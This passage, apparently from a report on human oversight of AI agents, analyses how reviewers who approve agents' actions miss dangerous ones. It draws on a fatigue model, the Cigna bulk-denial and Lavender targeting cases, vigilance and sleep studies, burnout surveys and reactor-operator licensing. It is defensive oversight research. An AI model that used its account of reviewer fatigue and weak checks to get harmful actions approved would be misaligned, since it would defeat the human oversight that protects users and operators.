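r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their reliability starts to fall. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, and then their reliability falls by two percentage points with each additional review. It is 0.5 at the fiftieth review and reaches its floor of 0.2 at the sixty-fifth.

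Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Of these, 83 counted as dangerous, including those that merely warranted a person's approval. A dangerous action gets through if the guard lets it run or if the reviewer misses it. For each reviewer capacity, Turan looked for the share of actions to send to the reviewer that let the fewest dangerous ones through.

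| Capacity (C) | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, sending the reviewer 64% of the actions lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending everything lets 57% through. The guard was poor at judging these actions, and could catch every dangerous one only by sending practically all the harmless ones too. Withholding some actions still reduced the share of dangerous ones that got through, because the reviewer was in better condition to judge the rest.

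A simple condition explains the result. Sending one more request brings a benefit only if that request is dangerous and the reviewer catches it. The cost falls on later requests, because each one now reaches a slightly more tired reviewer. If all dangerous requests are equally harmful, the extra request helps only when

p × r > L × n

where p is the chance that the extra request is dangerous, r is the reviewer's current reliability, L is the reliability lost per review, and n is the number of dangerous requests still to come before reliability reaches its floor. With r = 0.5, L = 0.02 and five dangerous requests to come, the right side is 0.1, so p must exceed 20%. A request with a 10% chance of being dangerous would do more good by running unchecked.

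That figure depends heavily on how many dangerous requests are still to come. If the expected number is 0.05 instead of five, p only has to exceed 0.2%. In ordinary coding work, where danger is rare, many more requests would pass this test than in Turan's list, where two actions in three were dangerous. The severity of the harm also matters, so a request that might erase a production database can deserve a review at a lower probability of danger than one that might spoil a draft.

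The guard also needs some ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. If it withheld requests at random, sending everything would be the best policy in this model, since even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions they see. The order of requests also matters. By the formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 125 actions should miss about 52% of the dangerous ones if these are spread evenly through the list. Turan's figure is 57%, so harmless actions probably tended to come early and use up the reviewer's best attention.

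Turan assumed the decline in reviewers' performance instead of measuring it, and says a study of real reviewers would have to establish its shape. The formula leaves out rest, so 65 reviews in an hour have the same effect as 65 in a week. It also starts from a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions, which is below the lowest rate the model allows. The percentages in the table therefore don't predict how real teams will perform. The condition is more useful, because anyone who measures how quickly their own reviewers' performance declines can put those numbers into it.

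### Bulk denials at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. According to internal records, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If it wasn't, the claim went to a doctor as a proposed denial. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening any patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. So the 1.2 seconds is an average over claims signed in bulk.

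At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours, or more than 40 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had made more sense to pay cheap claims than to deny them. Bulk signing removed most of that cost. By this account, the system was designed to give doctors little time, because careful review would have cost more than many of the denials saved.

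Cigna disputes much of this account. It says it uses PxDx to pay doctors faster for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and medical directors review those whose codes do not match. Denials come after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and the doctor who billed can resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code. When ProPublica asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description "incorrect" but declined to elaborate.

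If the 94% figure is right, the software was already sparing reviewers the easy cases, as Turan's guard does. The doctors still ended up with hundreds of thousands of denials. Filtering out easy cases helps only if reviewers have enough time for the rest.

Doctors who sign denials in bulk don't open the patient's file, so they can miss information that justifies a test. A defender could argue that individual review adds nothing when a test is useful only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists none of them. In ProPublica's main example, however, information in the file settled the case. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without the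 test. An outside reviewer who read the file found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

One case cannot show how common such errors were. The reported figures do not include the number of wrong denials or how many of them a doctor stopped, so we cannot calculate how often doctors caught errors. Appeals are a poor substitute, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. A congressional committee noted that about 80% of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were reversed. That figure is a poor guide to PxDx errors because those denials came from a different process, in which patients ask for approval before treatment, and because people probably appeal mainly when they have a good case.

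PxDx does not appear to have been AI in the usual current sense. Cigna says it involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Computer scientists would ordinarily call software that matches codes by fixed rules an algorithm, but neither side describes a system that learned from data. The case is relevant to AI approvals because a person had to sign a machine's recommendation and had almost no time to check it. It provides little evidence about how well people judge the less predictable output of a language model.

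The report prompted official inquiries. ProPublica wrote that by May 2023 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce had asked Cigna for documents, state insurance regulators were reviewing complaints, and the two bodies that accredit health insurers had opened investigations.

Patients also sued Cigna. California law allows only a physician or another competent health professional to deny a treatment as medically unnecessary. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd considered whether PxDx broke this rule. He wrote that, on the patients' account, doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request and so could not even oversee the algorithm. By that reasoning, a signature is not enough if the signer had no time to review anything. But a judge deciding a motion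 to dismiss takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors actually worked this way.

The ruling also went partly in Cigna's favour. Drozd found that PxDx had never handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. He dismissed the demands for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, Courthouse News reported. He let some plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and competed unfairly.

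In August 2026, the case was still more than a year from trial, which the court had scheduled for November 2027. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides told the court that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that its last corporate witness would testify in October. They had yet to argue whether the case could cover a whole class of patients.

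### Twenty-second checks in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israeli officers had approved people in Gaza as bombing targets after checks lasting about 20 seconds. The outlets had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war, according to a repost by Progressive Hub. The officers said a system called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants. At one point it listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets, according to Fortune (2024).

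In passages summarised by Longreads (2024), one officer said staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target. They mainly checked that the target was male. The army reportedly did not require officers to find out why the system had chosen someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. Another officer, whom Common Dreams quotes as "B.", also said verification took a few seconds.

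What the officers checked matters even more than how long they took. They told the reporters that the army knew Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. Checking that a target is male can catch a woman marked by mistake, but any man marked by mistake will pass, however attentive the officer is.

Some in the military saw human review as the obstacle. According to The Conversation, an intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every target was "not feasible at all". Whether it is feasible depends on how many reviewers there are and how many strikes commanders want. Spending an hour reviewing each of 37,000 people would occupy about 230 officers for a month. That is a lot of work, but an army could do it or approve fewer targets.

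In its reply to the Guardian, the Israeli military (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system in question "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures call for a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

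These accounts conflict more about what Lavender does than about the people who checked its output. The IDF describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did, so both could be accurate if officers under pressure did not follow the rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the two versions partly compatible and argues that the main ethical and legal issue is what analysts do after the machine's initial screening.

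Human Rights Watch (2024) gives the best evidence that Lavender is AI. It concludes that the system uses machine learning to score people, while officers set the score above which someone can become a target. In a 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit described a tool for "finding new terrorists" that learns from the records of known suspects and looks for similar people in the general population. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a system built on the same technology, but it could not document when and where the military used such tools or how officers combined them with other intelligence. RUSI points out in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems.

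The evidence about the reviewers is also weaker than in the Cigna case, where reporters saw spreadsheets that counted each doctor's cases. The 20-second figure is one unnamed officer's estimate of their own practice, and Fortune could not verify the sources' claims. In April 2024, UN special rapporteurs condemned Israel's use of Lavender and a related system, according to an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks Causing Civilian Harm* (2024). Their statement is the view of independent experts, not a court's finding about how officers approved targets.

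### Quotas and the cost of refusing

Employers can create time pressure without ordering anyone to approve. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. Cigna says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims, and ProPublica did not report any quota or bonus for denials. Still, a doctor who knows the company counts cases has a reason to work fast. At the reported pace, a doctor who spent three minutes reading one file could have signed 150 denials in that time.

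A formal quota that counts approvals and refusals equally still penalises refusals when they take longer. Suppose a reviewer must complete 20 requests an hour, each careful review takes three minutes, and a refusal takes another 15 minutes to write up. The reviewer has time to review every request carefully only if they approve all 20. One refusal leaves about two minutes and 13 seconds for each of the other 19 requests, and two refusals leave 80 seconds for each of the other 18.

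Reviewers who refuse to approve an action can also lose the goodwill of colleagues. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that deferring to the system becomes rational for the individual official when time is short, managers set productivity targets and superiors endorse the system. In his own research on automated tasks, people grew less able to detect errors over time, especially when the drawbacks of questioning the system seemed to outweigh the value of an independent check. The article is a short piece for policymakers and gives no figures for these effects, so it is better evidence that they occur than of how large they are.

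The standard theory of thresholds shows how much a reviewer's own incentives could matter. Suppose a missed danger is 1,000 times as harmful to an organisation as a false refusal, and one request in a hundred is dangerous. The organisation should want a refusal even when the evidence favours harmlessness by up to ten to one. Now suppose the reviewer bears the full consequences of every false refusal but expects only one miss in a hundred to be traced back to them. To that reviewer, a miss is only ten times as bad as a false refusal. They will refuse only when the evidence favours danger by about ten to one, and so will approve many requests that the organisation would want stopped.

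Some reviewers never learn about the errors they missed. A doctor who signs a mistaken denial is unlikely to hear of it, especially if the patient pays the bill.

There is little direct evidence about what happens to reviewers who refuse to sign off. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the system was unfair to patients, but ProPublica does not describe any doctor who withheld a signature. Perhaps nobody refused, or those who did, did not want to talk about it. A study of refusals would need records of overrides and of the reviewers' later ratings, promotions and departures, and employers have little reason to publish those records.

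### Blame without control

When an approved action does harm, the log contains the reviewer's name. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the reviewer's position a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure despite having little control over what the system did. This protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

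In its reply, the IDF said its directives make analysts responsible for examining every target independently. If commanders also demand targets faster than anyone can examine them, an analyst who approves the wrong person has broken the directives, but the commanders who set the pace have not. Spatola describes the same problem in public administration, where an official can remain formally responsible while relying on the machine.

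People do not always blame the reviewer, however. ProPublica named individual Cigna doctors and published their totals, but the patients sued the company. Judge Drozd's reasoning also supports blaming the employer, because the less time a company gives its doctors, the harder it is to argue that the doctors made the decision.

A lack of control does not always excuse the person who signs. A doctor who denies 60,000 claims in a month does not know which denials are wrong, but does know that nobody has read the files. Sterz and colleagues accept ignorance as an excuse, but this doctor can only partly claim it. Elish's argument fits better when the reviewer has good reason to think the check is real, as a developer might after reading a command that looks harmless. Someone who knowingly signs without checking bears some of the responsibility, though less if the alternative was losing their job.

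Spatola recommends that override rights work in practice as well as on paper. The reviewer with an hour to handle 100 requests needs a button to refuse a request, but also the authority to leave 80 waiting and a manager who will accept the delay.

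## Fatigue and burnout

A reviewer with few requests and plenty of time can still be too tired to judge them well. Sterz and colleagues count self-control among the conditions for effective oversight, and Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, say that fatigue can impair it. They add that poor working conditions can reduce motivation, which undermines another of those conditions, fitting intentions.

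Attention can slip within half an hour of watching a screen. Lost sleep and night work impair people over a shift, and burnout builds up over months. These problems can occur separately, so a well-rested new employee can still lose focus during a long watch, and someone who is burnt out may have slept well.

### Half an hour of watching

During the Second World War, British radar operators seemed to miss more submarines the longer they watched their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth's study of the problem, published in 1948, is the classic demonstration of the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over a long watch. People watched a clock whose pointer moved one small step every second, and had to press a key when it made a double step, which happened twelve times each half hour at irregular intervals. They caught about 85% of the double steps in the first half hour and about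 three-quarters in the second. The rate fell only slightly further over the rest of the two-hour watch.

The decline largely disappeared when Mackworth told people whether they had caught or missed each signal. Developers rarely get that kind of feedback when they miss a danger.

Later researchers asked whether people stop noticing signals or become more reluctant to report them. In many experiments people become more reluctant, as they do when signals are rare. Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979 that people also became worse at detecting signals, but only when events came quickly and they had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found signs of both changes, along with lapses in which people took in nothing.

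Psychologists also disagree about the cause. Some blame monotony, which lets the mind wander. In a 2008 review, Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that watching is hard work that uses up mental resources. They noted that people rate it as demanding and stressful. If monotony were the whole cause, a more demanding task should hold people's attention better. Parasuraman's 1979 result suggests the opposite, but mind wandering could still explain the lapses.

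Permission prompts differ from Mackworth's clock because the agent stops and waits for an answer. A developer who has switched on automatic approval and watches the agent's output, ready to interrupt, is doing something closer to Mackworth's task. The output can scroll past quickly, and the developer has to compare it with a remembered goal. Parasuraman found a loss of sensitivity under these conditions.

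Test driving is an example of this kind of watching. In 2012 and 2013 Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, let employees use an early system that drove on freeways but needed constant supervision. The employees had two hours of training and knew the company was monitoring them. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues) reports that every participant was clearly inattentive at some point, and some slept at the wheel for extended periods. Incautious behaviour occurred in 11% of sessions under 15 minutes and 66% of sessions over 30 minutes.

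Longer sessions also give people more time to slip up. If the short sessions averaged ten minutes and the risk per minute stayed constant, 41% of 45-minute sessions and 65% of 90-minute sessions would include incautious behaviour. The figures show that people who know about the monitoring may still stop paying attention, but we cannot tell whether drivers got worse as a session went on without knowing the average session lengths.

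### Lost sleep and night work

In 2010, Julian Lim and David Dinges combined the results of 70 articles on people who had gone without sleep for up to two days. Sleep loss harmed simple attention most. It increased lapses by 0.78 standard deviations, so the average sleep-deprived person lapsed more often than about 78% of rested people. The effect on the accuracy of reasoning was only 0.13 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. A tired reviewer may therefore be less likely to notice a danger, but still reason well enough about one they do notice.

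In 2008, Mathias Basner and colleagues tested a task closer to a reviewer's job. They had 24 volunteers judge simulated X-ray images of luggage, a quarter of which contained a gun or a knife. The volunteers repeated the task every two hours over five days, which included 35 hours without sleep. During the night they became less accurate and stopped more harmless bags. The next day, still without sleep, they missed more weapons. Fatigue can thus worsen a reviewer's judgement while lowering their approval rate at one time and raising it at another.

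Sleep loss can also make it harder to notice that circumstances have changed. In a 2015 experiment by Paul Whitney and colleagues, 13 people stayed awake for 62 hours while 13 others slept normally. Everyone learned by trial and error which items to respond to, then the researchers reversed the rule without warning. The sleep-deprived group was much worse at adjusting. A sleep-deprived reviewer might similarly keep trusting an agent after it began to misbehave, although very few reviewers go without sleep for as long as the people in the experiment did.

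Mildly short nights are more common, and people judge their effects poorly. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) assigned adults to four, six or eight hours in bed for two weeks. Performance declined steadily in the groups that got six hours or less, eventually matching that of people who had gone one or two nights without sleep. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose much less, so most seemed unaware of how impaired they were.

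*Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025) followed all eight safety operators of a Swedish shuttle service for two months. They slept less than six hours before 27% of their shifts, but rated themselves as sleepy in only 1%. Those ratings may have been accurate, since an occasional short night does less harm than two weeks of short nights. But the operators rated themselves only before and after each shift, so they could have missed a drowsy spell in the middle.

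Ahlström and colleagues had earlier recorded where operators looked during the first and last hours of a shift. Operators failed to look right in 38% of the situations that called for it, and failed to look behind the vehicle in 58%. They were generally alert enough, so operators who were checking badly would have passed a sleepiness test.

### Parole judges and the problem with decision records

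It is easy to draw wrong conclusions about fatigue from records of decisions, as the best-known attempt to study it this way shows. The records are still an attractive source because they are plentiful and sleep laboratories are expensive.

In 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on prisoners' requests for parole. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session, then returned to about 65% after a break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions had tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of refusing.

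Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random. The parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. If a session has eight prisoners with lawyers followed by four without, the success rate drops from 35% to 15% even if the judge never tires.

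That drop is much smaller than the one in the rulings, and Danziger and colleagues replied that their pattern remained after they took lawyers into account. Andreas Glöckner offered another explanation in 2016. Favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes, compared with 5.2 for refusals. If judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last places in a session go mostly to quick refusals. Glöckner's simulations reproduced part of the decline without any fatigue. Fatigue may still have contributed, but the records cannot show how much.

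Approval logs alone are weak evidence of fatigue because the requests change during a session. An agent may start by reading files and end by running tests. Developers tend to take breaks when they finish a task, so the first request after a break often belongs to a new task. A rise in approvals before lunch could come from safer requests, an impatient reviewer or a tired one.

Another difference is that the easy choice for a judge is to refuse, which leaves the prisoner where they are, while for a reviewer it is to approve, which lets the work continue. Fatigue would therefore be expected to lower the judge's approval rate and raise the reviewer's.

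### How researchers measure burnout

Burnout is lasting exhaustion, detachment and a reduced sense of effectiveness caused by work. The World Health Organization classifies it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. Researchers usually measure it with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, whose original version has 22 statements about feelings at work. People rate how often each statement applies to them, from never to every day, and receive separate scores for exhaustion, detachment and accomplishment.

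Researchers disagree about what score counts as burnout. In 2018, Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues reviewed 182 studies of doctors and found at least 142 definitions, with estimates of how many doctors were burnt out ranging from zero to about 80%. A burnout percentage therefore means little unless the scale and cut-off are also reported.

### Missile and drone crews

In late 2012, the US Air Force asked the research organisation RAND to study the people who operate, guard and maintain its nuclear missiles. RAND did not publish the results, but the Associated Press obtained a draft and reported on it in November 2013. About 100 people took part in confidential discussions and filled in questionnaires. They rated how often they felt, for example, tired, hopeless or trapped, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). RAND counted an average of 4 or more as burnout.

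The 13 launch officers averaged 4.4, as did 20 junior members of the security forces. Participants described staff shortages, faulty equipment and stifling management. One said they no longer cared whether things went properly and only wanted to stay out of trouble. A reviewer with that attitude, even a well-rested one, has lost what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent the whole force. If their scores had a standard deviation of one point, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8 to 5.0, a range that includes values below RAND's cut-off. Unhappy officers may also have been more willing to volunteer. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Missileer Burnout?*, 2013) that surveys with more than 3,500 and 7,000 participants put morale in the missile wings close to the Air Force average. But morale is not the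 same as burnout, and people may answer more cautiously when their own command runs the survey.

The Air Force later took the complaints seriously. After officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base cheated on proficiency exams, a review team interviewed 835 airmen and surveyed another 1,800. In *A year later* (2015), Lowther, who had served on one of the investigating teams, describes how staff cuts led to mistakes, which led to stricter inspections and more pressure on those who remained. The command responsible for the missiles received funding for 1,102 more positions.

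Nuclear launch officers had problems besides exhaustion. The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps* describes unvarying checklists, few moment-to-moment duties and understandable boredom. Launch officers carry out orders and do not judge a machine's proposals, so their work resembles AI approval mainly in its routine and in how severe a mistake could be.

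Drone crews are a closer match, since they watch screens for hours and sometimes make decisions with lethal consequences. In an Air Force survey reported by The New York Times in December 2011, 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots and 48% of sensor operators for the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone, had high "operational stress". The crews mainly blamed long hours and frequent shift changes caused by staff shortages. Operational stress is broader than burnout. Neither the drone survey nor the reported RAND results compared people's scores with their mistakes.

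### Tiredness among people who supervise AI

Supervising AI can also be tiring. In early 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside published a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. According to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

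The researchers also asked AI users whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond their cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% said yes. Respondents had to judge the cause of their fatigue as well as report it, and a single episode was enough for a yes. The researchers distinguish this "brain fry" from burnout. The two may even move in opposite directions, since workers who used AI to spend less time on repetitive tasks reported less burnout, according to Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* (2026).

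*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 about code review at a large software company. Of the 322 survey respondents who answered questions about fatigue, 56% felt more mentally drained by code review than before AI-assisted authoring, while 24% disagreed. In the same group, 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee said a switch had flipped, and "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

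Keeping up with the volume of reviews had also become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%, so the survey cannot separate the strain of reviewing AI-written code from the strain of reviewing more code. Respondents also had to judge from memory how their feelings had changed, and only 9% of the people invited took part.

Supervision can be draining even when AI reduces the total work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents had lightened their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both.

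Safety drivers in autonomous vehicles do this kind of supervision full time. Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 of them in China for *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), and some of their complaints resemble those of the missile crews. The drivers bore risks created by people further up the industry, had unclear responsibilities, saw few chances to develop and felt marginalised. These conditions could plausibly lead to burnout, but the interviews did not measure it.

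### Whether tired people know about their errors

In the brain fry survey, the affected workers reported making more mistakes, both minor ones and major ones with consequences for safety or important decisions. Evidence from medicine suggests caution in concluding from this that tired reviewers approve more bad actions, because errors that people report and errors that observers count can lead to different conclusions.

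Tait Shanafelt and colleagues (2010) surveyed 7,905 US surgeons and found that those with worse burnout scores were more likely to say they had recently made a major error. Amy Fahrenkopf and colleagues (2008) instead had staff search for medication errors made by 123 trainee paediatricians, 74% of whom met their definition of burnout. The burnt-out trainees made 0.45 errors a month each and the others 0.53, which is not a meaningful difference. Trainees with depression made about six times as many errors as those without.

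The second study found only 45 errors, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of burnout. Still, self-reports might exaggerate the connection, because exhausted people may judge their own work more harshly and because a serious mistake can cause distress rather than result from it.

Another problem with self-reports of wrong approvals is that reviewers often never learn what they missed. The most tired reviewers could report the fewest errors because they notice the fewest. An employer can use surveys to find out who feels exhausted, but not what those people wrongly approved.

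Wu and colleagues come closest to linking strain with approval. Developers who found handling approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand. The rank correlation was 0.22, so one ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The developers' answers concern code, not agents' actions, and approving code without understanding it is not always a mistake. Wu and colleagues leave open whether demanding supervision causes such approvals.

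### Limits on working hours

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits working hours rather than waiting for workers to report that they are tired. The limits, in Subpart I of its fitness-for-duty rule (10 CFR Part 26), cover control room operators, security staff and others whose work affects safety. Truck drivers have their own federal limits in 49 CFR Part 395. The table gives the main nuclear limits from the 2008 rule, as amended in 2011, and those for drivers who carry goods.

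| Limit | Nuclear plant workers | Truck drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Within a day | 16 hours of work in any 24, and 26 in any 48 | 11 hours of driving, within a 14-hour window |
| Within a week | 72 hours in any 7 days | no driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 in 8 |
| Rest between shifts | 10 hours, or 8 for some changes of schedule | 10 hours |
| Longer rest | 34 hours in any 9 days | 34 hours off restarts the weekly count |

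Nuclear plants must also give workers a minimum number of days off or limit them to an average of 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks. Managers can waive the limits only to prevent or reduce a threat to safety or security, and a supervisor must first assess the worker face to face. In May 2025, the president ordered the commission to revise its regulations wholesale, which could change these figures.

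The case for limits rests largely on sleep research and evidence from other industries. In a 2004 trial, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues randomly assigned trainee doctors in intensive care to different schedules, and observers followed them and counted their errors. Serious errors were 36% more common on a traditional schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more than on one with shorter shifts and fewer weekly hours.

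A larger trial by Landrigan and colleagues, published in 2020, had the opposite result. Six children's intensive care units eliminated shifts of 24 hours or more, and serious errors by trainee doctors rose from 79 to 97 per 1,000 patient-days. Each doctor was responsible for more patients on the new schedule, and the increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. An employer who shortens reviewers' shifts without hiring more reviewers could also cause more errors, because each reviewer would have less time for each request.

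Limits on hours also address only one of the three timescales. A 12-hour nuclear shift is legal, but attention can slip in the first half hour of watching. A cap on hours would not have repaired the missile crews' equipment or changed how their managers treated them.

The EU's AI Act sets no comparable limits for people who oversee AI. Article 14 requires systems to let overseers remain aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither limits shift length, the time between breaks or the number of decisions per hour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) finds more generally that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require at each decision. It recommends that organisations rotate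 overseers and train them to recognise fatigue.

Some reviewers have legal limits on their hours because of their job. Favaro and colleagues note that Part 395 applies when Waymo tests commercial vehicles, so a safety driver in a self-driving truck has a maximum shift. General labour law also protects many employees, and the EU's Working Time Directive limits the average week to 48 hours. But a developer in Europe could spend eight hours approving agents' commands, without a proper alertness test, and not break any rules on AI oversight.

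### The missing link to wrong approvals

No published study has measured reviewers' burnout and then counted how many dangerous AI actions they approved. Anthropic counted dangerous approvals in a test with paid testers but did not report how tired the testers were. The surveys of AI users measured tiredness but not dangerous approvals. Wu and colleagues list the effect of demanding supervision as a hypothesis for future research.

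If burnout reduced the catch rate from 60% to 50%, a study of this kind would need nearly 400 seeded dangerous requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if the same reviewers saw several, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Researchers would also have to measure sleep, workload and depression, any of which could also lower the catch rate. Reviewers would have to trust that their employer would never see their scores. RAND promised confidentiality to everyone in its study so that they could speak freely.

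## What certification tests and what it misses

Rest and a short queue help only if the reviewer can recognise a dangerous request. In many hazardous jobs, a regulator or employer checks this kind of ability through certification, a formal finding that a person is fit to do the work.

To certify people for a task, an organisation defines the task, trains people for it, examines them, authorises those who pass, re-examines them at intervals, and withdraws authority from those who are no longer fit. A mistake in an early step affects all the later ones. Suppose a company certifies developers to approve agents' commands, and defines the task as knowing what each command does. Its course and exam might never mention scripts, so a developer could get full marks and still approve `python3 setup.py` without opening the file.

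### How US reactor operators earn and keep a licence

Nuclear control rooms have one of the most complete certification chains. Only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and trainees and students working under supervision, may operate the controls of a US commercial reactor. The table summarises the main rules for power reactors in the NRC's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, as they stood in January 2025.

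| Stage | Main requirement | Problem it should detect or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Task definition | Each plant analyses its operators' duties and bases training goals on them | Duties missing from the course and exam |
| Training | The plant's own programme, with at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, on the plant or a simulator | People who have only read about the work |
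| Written exam | Questions sampled from 14 subjects, plus 7 more for senior operators, who direct others | Gaps in knowledge |
| Operating test | A walk through the plant and, normally, a simulator session, sampled from 13 kinds of task | People who know what to do but can't do it |
| Medical exam | Before licensing and every two years | Health conditions that could cause errors |
| Authorisation | A six-year licence for one facility | People working on equipment they never trained for |
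| Regular practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months | Skills rusty from disuse |
| Requalification | A written exam in each training cycle of up to two years, and an operating test every year | Skills and knowledge lost since the first exam |
| Withdrawal | The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence, for example for conduct that endangers safe operation | Unsafe behaviour by people who passed |

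The written exam and the operating test reveal different weaknesses. In the written exam, candidates answer questions about how the chain reaction behaves and why the plant has its operating limits. In the operating test, they have to identify alarms, take the right action and work as part of the control room team. Someone who can explain every alarm on paper may still choose the wrong response when several sound at once. An equivalent operating test for people who approve an AI's commands would give them a realistic stream of requests, some dangerous, with work waiting on each answer.

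Requalification matters most for events that operators almost never see. The NRC lists 27 procedures and faults for operators to practise where they apply to the plant. Operators practise twelve of these every year, including a loss of reactor coolant and a loss of electrical power. An operator may go a career without a serious coolant leak, so ordinary shifts cannot maintain the skill of handling one. Reviewers of AI actions have the same problem with a type of attack that appears once a year.

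Under the rule on regular practice, time away is a reason to doubt an operator's skill, even if they have passed every exam. An operator who works too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning. The exams also draw on reports of real incidents, and training programmes that use the NRC's preferred method must be revised based on how their graduates perform at work. A company that certifies reviewers could similarly add each harmful approval it discovers to its next exam.

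AI agents change much faster than reactors. A reactor simulator used for the required training exercises must match the plant's most recent load of fuel, but the model behind an AI agent may change every few months. A certificate as specific as a reactor operator's licence would need renewal whenever a new model made different kinds of mistakes. Some of the skill still carries over, because a command that deletes a database does the same thing whichever model proposes it.

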